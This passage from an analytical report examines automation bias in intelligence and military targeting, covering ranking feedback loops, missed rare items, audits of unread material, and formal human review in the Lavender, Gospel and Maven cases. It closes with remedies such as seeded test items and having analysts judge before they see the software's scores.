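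The evidence is strongest for the effect of clicks on rankings. Experiments with music recommendation showed that when software promotes what earlier users chose, differences that began by chance can grow very large. The same could happen among analysts who share a ranking, because their clicks partly reflect each item's place in the list. Engineers have developed corrections for this position bias in commercial systems, and Stray expects those corrections to be adequate for intelligence.

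There is less evidence that rankings change what people believe. Several simulations have found that users end up with an ever narrower range of content, or split into groups that see different things. But these simulations typically assume that people's preferences move towards what they have already seen, and that assumption accounts for much of the result. It has some support from psychology, since people tend to like things more after repeated exposure. Evidence from real platforms was mixed when Stray wrote in 2023. A review of hundreds of studies found that digital media use was associated with political polarisation, but experiments that paid people to stay off social media for several weeks found effects in both directions. A professional's assessment of a missile programme may also be harder to change than a person's taste in music.

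Stray supports the last step, from beliefs to collection, by arguing that agencies can't collect everything and that their earlier conclusions influence what they collect next. He quotes Richards Heuer, whose 1999 book for the CIA told analysts to look for evidence that disproves their hypotheses. Heuer warned that if analysts reject a hypothesis just because it is unproven, they will stop looking for evidence that might support it. This is a good reason to expect a loop, but Stray offers no measurement of one in an agency.

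Analysts could in principle correct the ranking themselves, for instance by asking for a wider range of sources or for evidence against their current theory, but Stray doubts that this would be enough. Few users of commercial recommenders use the controls, and analysts whose beliefs the ranking has already shaped may see nothing to correct.

### Learning only from what people read

A system can have a lasting blind spot even if nobody's beliefs change, because retraining tends to correct estimates of relevance that are too high but not those that are too low. Suppose one in 25 call transcripts in a certain dialect is relevant, but the software handles the dialect badly and estimates one in 1,000. It ranks nearly all of them too low for anyone to read, so no analyst marks them as relevant, and the next batch of training data contains nothing to correct the estimate. If the software instead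 estimated that one in 25 freight invoices was relevant when the truth was one in 1,000, analysts would open them, find them useless and mark them as irrelevant, which would tend to correct the estimate at the next retraining.

This adds to the warning by Babuta and colleagues that software trained on past cases may reveal only threats that resemble them. An agency's past cases include only the threats it found. If it has only caught buyers who used the furnace's trade name, its files contain no examples of buyers who wrote "oven", and a ranker trained on those files will have none to learn from.

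Testing the ranker on the same files won't expose the problem. Suppose the agency knows of 120 relevant messages and the software finds 114 of them, a recall of 95%. If there are another 80 that neither the analysts nor the software has found, the true recall is 57%. Babuta and colleagues recommend that agencies keep re-evaluating a model's precision and recall after they start using it. Analysts can easily check precision from the items they open, but somebody has to look at the rest to check recall.

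### Rare things are easy to miss

An analyst who opens a low-ranked item may still not see that it matters. In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans, and found that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. In a later experiment, which Wolfe describes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-rays of luggage.

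The best evidence on professionals comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists in Boston. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single session.

| Who searched, and for what | Missed when half the images had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
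|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, objects in cluttered pictures | 7% | 30% (1 in 100) |
| Volunteers, guns and knives in luggage | about 20% | about 40% (1 in 50) |
| Radiologists, breast cancers | 12% | 30% (about 1 in 100) |

Radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in their normal work, and all six readers in the later session found seven of those 15. Cancer frequency differed between the two settings, and the radiologists also knew that the later session was an experiment. But they would probably try harder with what they thought were real patients, which makes the result more striking.

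Some of these misses may be keypress errors. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had 20 young adults look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. When one picture in 50 contained a tool, participants missed 31% of the tools, but those who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed only 10%. They had apparently seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. Participants took under three seconds per picture on average, so an analyst who spends a minute on an email is less likely to make this error. But radiologists also take their time, and they still missed more cancers in normal work.

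An earlier laboratory study, which both papers cite, found that the frequency of disease had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. Evans and colleagues point out that readers can become more reluctant to call a doubtful case suspicious without getting worse at telling sick from healthy. They add that this reluctance is usually sensible, because a doubtful case is probably healthy when disease is rare. In their own study, the false alarm rate was 20% in normal work and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance.

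Ranking should help with this problem at the top of the list and make it worse at the bottom. In the earlier example, 12% of the top 1,000 messages were relevant, compared with only about one in 12,500 below the cut-off. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) is the closest experiment to that situation, and used data from a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These rates can't be applied directly to analysts, because reading a report is different from scanning a suitcase, but an agency should not assume that its staff will recognise every important message they open.

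Software that flags some items may also make people less careful with the others. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports four experiments in which 152 participants with no medical training looked for simulated cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. A message from the computer correctly flagged 20 of the cancers and wrongly flagged 90 healthy images. Overall, participants missed a larger share of the unflagged cancers than of the flagged ones, although the reverse was true in one experiment. The study had no group working without the computer, so part of the gap may come from correct flags helping people find cancers.

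The gap was wider, however, when the computer showed a verdict, such as "Cancer Absent", for every image than when it showed a message only for suspected cancers. An analyst who sees a score of 0.02 beside a message might be discouraged in the same way. It would be better for an agency to hide the scores from the people who check low-ranked items.

Mixing in items with known answers can reduce these misses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display in ten. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers added 50 displays that each contained a T and pointed out the T afterwards. In a second experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os. When the extra displays all contained the same letter, students got better at finding only that letter. Adding examples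 from old cases to analysts' reading might therefore help them spot similar threats but not new kinds, the same weakness that Babuta and colleagues feared in the software.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven other remedies, including making people slow down and having them work in pairs. The only one that increased detection was showing people bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

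### Auditing the unread pile

Reading a random sample of the unread items is the most direct way to find out what the ranking leaves out. Every item has the same chance of selection, so the sample doesn't depend on anyone's theory about where the software goes wrong.

Relevant items may be too rare for a random sample to find reliably. In the earlier example, 80 of the 999,000 unread messages are relevant. A team that reads 200 messages a day would take three weeks to read a random sample of 3,000. That sample would contain 0.24 relevant messages on average, with a 79% chance of containing none. If the readers failed to recognise 30% of the relevant messages they read, they would find only 0.17 on average.

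An audit that finds nothing is also poor evidence that the ranking works. If nearly 1,000 relevant messages were unread, a sample of 3,000 would still miss them all about one time in 20. So a clean result could come from a ranker with 60% recall or one with 11%. The team would need to read about 37,000 messages, which would take 37 working weeks, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 80 messages.

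Random audits are more useful when relevant items are more common. If one unread item in 100 mattered, the same sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 of them, enough for a reasonable estimate of how much the ranking misses. Random audits can also reveal a large failure, such as a software update that sends every message from a productive source to the bottom of the ranking.

### Better places to look

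An agency can find more by choosing which messages to read, though each choice leaves something out. The comparison below uses the same example and adds assumptions about where the 80 missing messages are.

| What the team reads | Messages read | Relevant ones among them, on average | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of everything unread | 3,000 | 0.24 | Nearly everything |
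| Random sample from just below the cut-off | 3,000 | 20 | Items ranked very low |
| Sample of unread dialect transcripts | 100 | 3.6 | Problems with other kinds of item |
| Top 1,000 of a second, independent ranking | at most 940 new ones | 40 | Items that both rankings put low |

The second row uses the flag from the earlier example, which picked out 10,178 messages, including 180 of the 200 relevant ones. If those were also the 10,178 highest-ranked messages, the 9,178 just below the cut-off would contain 60 of the 80 missing relevant messages. Sampling there is a good way to find out whether the cut-off is too high. But the other 20 would be scattered among nearly 990,000 messages, and they may be the ones the software is worst at recognising.

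Sampling each kind of item separately is better at finding such blind spots. If the agency holds 500 transcripts in the difficult dialect and 18 relevant ones are still unread, a sample of 100 would take half a day to read and would have only about a 2% chance of missing all 18. Somebody has to suspect the dialect first, unless the agency routinely takes a small sample from every source and language.

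A second ranker built differently can find relevant items that the first one missed, and the overlap between their results can be used to estimate how many both missed. Suppose the first ranker's top 1,000 includes 120 relevant messages and the second's includes 100, with 60 appearing in both. The second ranker found half of the first's 120. If it also found half of all relevant messages, there are 200 in total. Together the two rankers found 160, so both missed 40.

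The estimate is only valid if the rankers' mistakes are independent. If both learned from the same analysts' marks, they will tend to miss the same messages. If this raises the overlap from 60 to 90, the calculation estimates 133 relevant messages in total and 90% recall for the first ranker, when its recall is really 60%. The second ranker should therefore use different training data, or a different method such as handwritten rules, even if that makes it less accurate.

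An agency could also test the software with seeded items. It might write 100 realistic messages about buying furnaces, add them to the incoming data and count how many reach the top 1,000. If 60 did, recall for messages of that kind would probably be between 50% and 70%. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use inserted mammograms in a similar way to audit radiologists. However, people can only write the kinds of message they have thought of, and a smuggler may send other kinds.

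Finally, an agency can reserve some reading time for material that the software has not ranked. If a team spent a tenth of its day on 20 unread messages picked at random, it would find a relevant one about once in two and a half years. Analysts should do better by following a line of enquiry, such as reading everything from one port for a week or looking for evidence against the theory that the shipping agent is the main supplier. To make time for this, the team would have to skip the 20 lowest items on that day's list, which would contain two or three relevant messages at the average precision of 12%, and probably fewer. It may help if someone outside the team chooses the line of enquiry, because the ranking may already have influenced the team's ideas about where to look.

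### Expert ratings in place of clicks

These checks can show what the ranking misses, but they don't change what it learns from. Stray proposes replacing clicks, at least in part, with expert ratings of analytic quality. He suggests starting from an existing tool such as the IC Rating Scale, which scores reports against the standards in ICD 203, the US directive on intelligence analysis. Raters would score a sample of the system's output. The agency could then compare versions of the software before installing them and watch for a drop in scores afterwards.

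The agency could also use the ratings in the ranking. It would train a model to predict how an expert would rate a selection, and the ranker would use that prediction to choose what to show. YouTube and Facebook do something similar with user surveys. They ask a small share of users questions such as whether an item was worth their time, and predict how everyone else would answer.

The main obstacle to such an evaluation is the skilled labour it requires. Stray doesn't estimate how much, but if each rating took half an hour, one analyst would need about three months to make 1,000 ratings. By contrast, fifty analysts who each open 60 items a day produce 3,000 clicks daily without extra work. Stray leaves open whether ordinary users or a special team should do the rating, which scale to use, and whether raters should judge single items or a whole selection, but he argues that no automated intelligence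 system is credible without this kind of evaluation.

Expert raters have biases too, and Stray accepts that their feedback could make a system at best as unbiased as a careful analyst. Ratings alone also wouldn't solve the problem of unread items. A rater can tell that a selection contains only one point of view, but won't know that it lacks the message naming the buyer unless they have seen that message. Giving raters time to search the collection before they score a selection would help, but it would make each rating more expensive.

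## When does human review become a formality?

A reviewer with 400 flagged cases and an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewer can finish only 48. The agency can find seven or eight more reviewers, leave 352 cases for later, or ask for a quicker look at all 400. The quicker look costs nothing extra, and the agency can still say that a person reviewed every case.

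Review is a formality when the reviewer would have given the same answer whatever the underlying records contained. In seventy-two seconds, a reviewer can read the shipping agent's email and see that it concerns a furnace, but can't open the customs declaration and the passenger record and work out whether Petr Novak or his cousin took the flight. Without time for that, the reviewer can still press "approve" or "reject", but has little to go on except the software's score.

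Software speeds up flagging much more than checking. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, gives an extreme example. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that software called the Gospel then produced 100 a day, which is about 730 times the earlier rate. Checking could keep up only if the military took on far more analysts or had them do much less checking per target.

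### Lavender in Gaza

The most disputed case is Lavender, another Israeli system, which scored people instead of buildings. Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published in April 2024, draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked with AI that generated targets.

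According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for people with similar features. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people. Babuta and colleagues had advised GCHQ against this kind of system, which scores individual people.

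One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers also said the system was wrong in about 10% of cases and that the army knew this. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were listed by mistake.

Checking a person's sex would catch few of the errors the officers described. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, because their communications resembled those of militants. It also marked people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. These last two errors are failures of record linkage. A reviewer would have to go back to the records to find them, but officers were not required to look at the raw intelligence.

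The 10% figure came from a test about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that about 90% were correctly identified. The army then approved Lavender for general use. The sample was large enough for the purpose, since with 300 people the true figure would probably lie between 86% and 93%. But the result applies only to the threshold in force at the time. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that at times the looser definition brought in civil defence workers and police.

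Suppose 20,000 people were above the original threshold and lowering it added 17,000 more. If 60% of the people added were militants, 6,800 were not. Anyone relying on the earlier test would have expected 1,700. Nobody could have detected the higher error rate from 20-second reviews.

The Israeli military rejected this account and published its reply to the Guardian. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants whom soldiers could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected harm to civilians each time.

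The denial about prediction is hard to accept. Abraham obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the military's own data science centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, though he stressed that people made the decisions. The statement about directives is easier to reconcile with the officers' account, because an army can require independent examination and still let its staff skip it. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), a legal commentary, also found the two accounts at least partly compatible. It argued that Lavender could have been a useful starting point if enough analysts had investigated each name.

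Dwoskin's investigation, which came out eight months after Abraham's, drew on more than a dozen people familiar with the military's systems. It confirmed that Lavender scored people, and reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources or analysts to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the military cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration, and another source said at times the only check was that the target was male.

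Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation in a footnote to their paper on West Point cadets. They conclude that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the military's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders had accepted. The conclusion about commanders is well supported, but the one about review times goes further than the evidence, because three minutes was not always the minimum if some soldiers checked only the target's sex or checked nothing. Dwoskin does not say how common such cases were, and the accounts from Abraham's officers don't cover every unit, so the length of a typical review remains unknown.

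### An officer's deference or an army's policy?

Both investigations describe commanders who relaxed the checks, which matters more than exactly how many seconds each check took. According to Abraham's sources, the army asked officers to treat Lavender's output as an order. An officer may have obeyed without particularly trusting the software. To tell whether an individual officer showed automation bias, one would need to know what that officer did when free to check.

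The officers may also have been right about how accurate the system was, if they believed it was correct nine times in ten and it was. Their superiors had decided that an error rate of one in ten was acceptable. One of Abraham's sources defended this, saying that it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, and that the army accepted the risk of killing civilians by mistake. That is a judgement about how much a wrongful death matters, and a better understanding of AI wouldn't necessarily change it.

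B. offered a different defence, saying he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger may well distort judgement, but his argument supports using a score alongside a careful reviewer at least as well as it supports dropping the review. Testing it would also require knowing how often the older, slower process picked the wrong person.

The military was short of time partly by its own choice. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock early in the war. The table shows how long they would have needed to review each of 37,000 people once if they had shared the work equally.

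| Time per person reviewed | Total hours | Time for each of 300 soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 6 hours |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 | 21 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 617 hours, or 77 eight-hour shifts |

These figures are rough because some of the 300 did other work and the centre also had to vet the Gospel's targets. Even so, spending ten minutes per person on the list would have taken each of the 300 less than three shifts. Spending five hours per person would have taken eleven weeks without a day off, so the military could not have given everyone the most thorough vetting that Dwoskin describes, though it could have shortened the list.

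Commanders further up often didn't know the machine was involved, so they could not have knowingly deferred to it. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but Dwoskin's sources said that reports to senior leaders did not distinguish algorithms' findings from people's. One former official doubted that even the person preparing the report always knew. A commander who approved such a finding might think an analyst had assessed the evidence, when the only person to look at it had spent a few minutes confirming the machine's score.

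The troops in the Gaza division who skipped corroboration come closest in either account to individual over-reliance. But poor training is also an organisation's responsibility, and one source's description doesn't show whether the troops trusted Lavender, felt pressed for time or copied other units.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The US military used the Maven Smart System on a large scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. It is the system that reportedly let 20 soldiers match a targeting cell of 2,000. Besides marking possible targets in images, it lets a user compare the aircraft and missiles available for a strike and order the strike from the same screen. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many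 as would once have been possible.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that commanders could use Maven to generate lists of targets by type, such as missile batteries or radar stations, and rank them by strategic importance. The lists relied on Anthropic's model Claude. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic as a supplier after the two disagreed over how the Pentagon could use Claude. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

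The pace of strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a given target. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in 38 days averages one about every four minutes. But many teams work at once, and staff may have studied a fixed site such as an air base for years before a war.

Little else about the human part is public. According to the host of a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, has said that people make the final decisions to strike. The Pentagon and Palantir, which makes the software, declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how Maven had performed. CSIS says that users can validate the AI's labels quickly and that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. It gives figures and examples to support the claim about speed, but no error rates to support the one about rigour.

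Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the opposite view. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that a target is legitimate. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly warned that a person's approval may not amount to control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Neither Feldstein's remark nor the witnesses' warning includes a measured review time.

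The debate centres on a strike on the first day, when a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the southern city of Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. US officials have told several news organisations that the United States was responsible. As of late November 2026, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

Accounts of what caused the strike differ. Klare cites a preliminary military assessment that intelligence maps still showed the school as part of a neighbouring base, and that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But he considers it unclear whether AI played a role, and officials told the New York Times in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the base would have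 been a "deliberate" target, which planners choose in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. O'Connor mentions other reports that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI were to blame.

Another detail suggests that the time available for review was less decisive than it seemed. According to The Decoder, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, an analyst had noticed and recorded changes at the site years earlier, but the people planning the strike missed the note, and the military's systems were not connected to each other. If so, the military already had the information it needed, and nobody linked it to the target. A reviewer who had only the target file could not have found the note, however long they studied the file.

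Such errors predate Maven. The legal scholar Crootof (2026) recalls the 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians after the military misidentified them. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI that merely copies the existing process can make the same mistakes faster. His account fits what is known about Minab, whether or not an algorithm put the school on the list.

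### Reviewers who overruled the system

Human review can work even when the software is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who take calls about children who may be at risk and decide which families a social worker should visit. Software showed them a risk score for each call. For a time, it miscalculated some information about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, so the displayed score differed from the one the model should have given.

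The call workers didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They were good at spotting cases whose score was too low, and tended to send a social worker anyway. Among families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, more than half of the visits led to the family receiving services, which suggests the workers had good reason to send someone.

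The workers' decisions also seem to have improved overall after the software arrived. The share of visits that led to services or concerned a family with an open case rose from 37% to 44%. Other changes in the same period could explain the rise, and the figures don't cover children whom nobody visited. De-Arteaga and colleagues observed real decisions, so their findings carry more weight than those of an experiment with volunteers.

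*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, emphasises that the workers could see the correct information in other data systems and were free to act on it. They had also spoken to the caller, so they had evidence the score did not include. The army told officers to treat Lavender's output as an order and did not require them to open the intelligence behind it, so they had neither the same freedom nor the same evidence. The planners at Minab may have been free to reject the target but apparently never saw the evidence against it.

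People who have the right evidence and the power to act on it can still reject it, as the crew of the Vincennes did in 1988 before they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues simplify the case when they say the crew rejected a correct identification, because the ship's system mainly supplied readings rather than identifying the aircraft. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's data showed the airliner climbing, as expected after take-off, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

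The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, and about seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch. Time pressure seems to have made the crew cling to what they already feared, though it is usually blamed for making people accept whatever the machine suggests. In both situations people stop looking at the evidence, so how often reviewers overrule the software is a poor measure of how carefully they review.

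### What the rules require

Babuta and colleagues worried that a decision could become automated in practice, with the person formally in charge simply accepting the software's output. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a more recent commentary from the same institute, RUSI, warns that armed forces may give up human consideration to act faster as AI tools become routine. UK law does little to prevent either outcome.

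Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018 forbids MI5, MI6 and GCHQ from relying entirely on automated processing of personal data to make a decision that significantly affects someone. There are exceptions, including one for decisions that the law requires or authorises. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended Part 4 so that a decision counts as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it.

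An officer with 20 seconds and a "reject" button has such an opportunity. For police forces and most other organisations, the test under the same 2025 Act is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", which would at least let a court consider what the reviewer did. The test for the intelligence services is much easier to pass, and a purely formal review would probably be enough.

The Act has other gaps. When the law authorises an entirely automated decision, the agency must normally tell the person affected, who then has a month to ask the agency to reconsider or to make a new decision with human involvement. But the agencies are exempt from this duty, and from the ban itself, where national security requires it, so a person under secret investigation is unlikely to be told. The rules also cover only decisions that significantly affect a person, such as putting the shipping agent under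 surveillance. Leaving the message that scored 0.69 unread would hardly count, even if it mattered to the missile case.

American rules concentrate on the finished report. ICD 203 requires analysts to describe their sources, explain their uncertainty and consider alternative explanations. These requirements would help with the problem Dwoskin found in Israel, where leaders couldn't tell which findings came from an algorithm. But an analyst can meet every standard in ICD 203 using the 60 items that a ranking supplied, because the standards concern how well the evidence supports the conclusion. A separate 2025 directive, ICD 505, covers how the agencies govern AI.

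International texts mention automation bias directly, but in general terms. Kahn and colleagues quote a political declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use or approve such systems, so that they understand the systems' limits and are less prone to automation bias. A May 2025 draft from UN talks on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias. Training addresses individual deference, but it would not have helped an Israeli officer whose superiors had already decided that he did not need to check.

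In Britain, the secrecy that Privacy International criticises is central to the argument, because it prevents the public from finding out whether an analyst spends ten minutes or ten seconds on a flagged person. In the Liberty case, the government argued that no meaningful intrusion occurs before the agencies select data for examination, a position that relies on the human stage as a safeguard. If software does most of the selecting, that argument depends heavily on how carefully people examine what it selects. IPCO's inspectors have the access to find out, but the main questions about AI that they announced in 2025 did not concern how carefully people review its output.

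## What reduces both undue reliance and undue distrust?

To correct both mistakes, an agency first has to find out how often analysts make each one. Asking them isn't enough, because their opinion of the advice may not match how much they rely on it. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated diagnostic advice as lower in quality when it came from an AI, but they relied on it anyway. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes this result in a review of 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. About a third of the experiments concerned healthcare and five concerned defence. Much of the evidence on remedies therefore comes from people reading medical scans rather than from intelligence analysts.

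### Measuring both errors with seeded items

An agency can test analysts as well as software by placing seeded items among real work. For example, each item could be a pair of records that the agency already knows to concern either the same man or two different men. The analyst studies the records and answers "same" or "different", then sees the software's answer and gives a final one. The useful pairs are those on which the analyst and the software first disagree, because the analyst then has to choose between the two answers.

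| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 40 | 20 |
| Analyst switches to the software's answer | 22 | 5 |
| Analyst keeps the first answer | 18 | 15 |
| Mistakes | 45% of good advice refused | 25% of bad advice taken |

The analyst ends up right on 37 of the 60 pairs, compared with 20 if they had ignored the software and 40 if they had always followed it. Using the software therefore helped this analyst a lot, but always following it would have been slightly better.

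Counting only how often the analyst switched, which was 27 times out of 60 (45%), would hide most of this. Someone who switched 27 times at random would, on average, take 18 pieces of good advice and 9 of bad, and would be right on only 29 pairs.

If the analyst is right 80% of the time without help, collecting 60 disagreements would take about 225 seeded pairs, 25 of them with a wrong answer from the software. At five pairs a day, that is nine weeks. Even then, the results for one person would be rough. Following five out of 20 pieces of bad advice is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 49%, so an agency should pool results across a team before drawing conclusions.

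The seeded pairs also mustn't make the software look much worse than it is, or analysts will sensibly distrust it. An analyst who reviews 60 real links a day, three of them false, sees an error rate of 5%. Five seeded pairs a day in the proportions above would raise it only to about 5.5%. The agency would have to remove every seeded pair before it reached a report.

A bigger difficulty is that asking for a first answer changes how people treat the second. The method may therefore underestimate how much analysts defer to the software in ordinary work, where the score is on the screen from the start. The agency could check this by giving some analysts the same pairs with the software's answer already showing, and others the pairs with no answer. If analysts get 80% right unaided but only 50% when they see a wrong answer first, the 30-point difference measures the harm.

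Analysts may resent hidden tests. Dstl advises anyone who surveys analysts about their workload to get the analysts' consent, assure them that their performance isn't under review, and keep that promise. The same advice suits seeded items, whose results would be more tempting to use in someone's appraisal. Dstl also recommends letting a system's users help define how it is evaluated. Analysts would know, for example, which false links are plausible enough to be worth testing.

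### Judging before seeing the score

People who see an answer before the evidence tend to start from that answer and look for evidence that supports it. Making them commit to their own answer first should weaken this effect. In two experiments by Agudo and colleagues (2024), a total of 240 people assessed whether a defendant was guilty. Those who saw an AI's assessment before forming their own view were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

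The most encouraging result in Romeo and Conti's review comes from Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who had 199 people choose substitutes for ingredients. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion straight away with an explanation or an estimate of its uncertainty. When the AI was right, both approaches worked about equally well, so the extra effort caused no obvious increase in rejection of good suggestions. But participants trusted and liked these versions less, so an agency that chose software by its analysts' preferences might reject the version that helped them most.

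Results with doctors were more mixed. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) tested 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Showing them the AI's advice before they judged improved their accuracy overall, although it misled them when it was wrong. Doctors who judged first sometimes stuck to their own answer too firmly when the AI disagreed, and could trust the AI too much after it agreed. Two other experiments, on 124 police officers and 114 people in mental healthcare, found no automation bias, but participants favoured advice that matched what they already thought. Asking such people to write down a first answer could make them more attached to it.

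Analysts also need time to reconsider their first judgement after seeing the machine's suggestion. Cao and colleagues (2023) had 40 people answer, see an AI's suggestion and answer again, and found that those with less time for the second answer were more influenced by the suggestion. In an agency, recording a first judgement might take 20 seconds per item, or 20 minutes a day for an analyst who opens 60 items. If managers don't allow for this extra time, the analyst will probably spend less time reconsidering.

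Reading the material before seeing the machine's ranking may benefit morale. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which people who saw an automated ranking of job candidates before reading about them were less satisfied with their decisions, and felt less capable, than people who read first.

This remedy can't help with triage, because nobody can judge a million messages before the software sorts them. It applies once an analyst opens an item.

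### Hiding or shuffling the ranks

An agency can use a ranking to choose the day's 60 items and then show them in random order without scores. The analyst still benefits from the selection but can't treat an item's rank as evidence that it matters.

How much an analyst loses from shuffling depends on whether they finish the batch. Suppose ten of the 60 items are relevant, and the ranking puts seven of them in the top half. An analyst who reads all 60 loses nothing. One who has to stop after 30 would read seven relevant items in ranked order, but only five on average in random order. Shuffling therefore suits short batches that people reliably complete.

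The case for shuffling candidate lists rests mainly on an experiment in which fingerprint examiners missed more matches further down a list. The experiment didn't test whether shuffling helps. If examiners treated rank as evidence, shuffling should help once they know that the order means nothing. But if they were simply less attentive by the twelfth print, it would only change which matches they missed.

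Hiding a score can also remove information if the software used records the analyst hasn't opened. Revealing the score after the analyst's first judgement avoids most of that loss. In the fact-checking experiment that divided statements between people and GPT-4o, showing people GPT-4o's estimates for the unclear cases added almost nothing, so hiding a score may sometimes remove little useful information.

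### Showing tested error rates

Analysts need to know how accurate software is to rely on it the right amount. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets switched more often when the instructions described the adviser as well tested, which suggests that such information can change behaviour. The finding doesn't show that people will use this information to pick out the wrong answers.

Romeo and Conti note that several research teams have proposed showing how uncertain an AI is about each answer. In the ingredient experiment, however, uncertainty estimates worked less well than making people think first. Tatasciore and Loft (2025) gave students managing simulated uncrewed vehicles feedback meant to correct their trust, but it didn't help them recognise bad recommendations. Romeo and Conti call such feedback "proven" not to help, which is too strong for one experiment with 160 undergraduates.

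A single overall error rate can hide where the errors are concentrated. If 50 of 1,000 proposed links are false, for example, the errors may be concentrated in links between names written in different scripts.

| Type of link | Links | False | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both names in the same script | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Names in different scripts | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| All links | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

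An analyst has time to check 100 of 1,000 links thoroughly. If the analyst knows only that 5% of the links are false, they might choose 100 at random and would find about five false ones. If they know the error rate for each type of link, they would check the 100 links between scripts and could find all 32 false ones in that group. The error rates also give the analyst good reason to accept most of the other 900 links without a long investigation, so they should reduce undue distrust as well.

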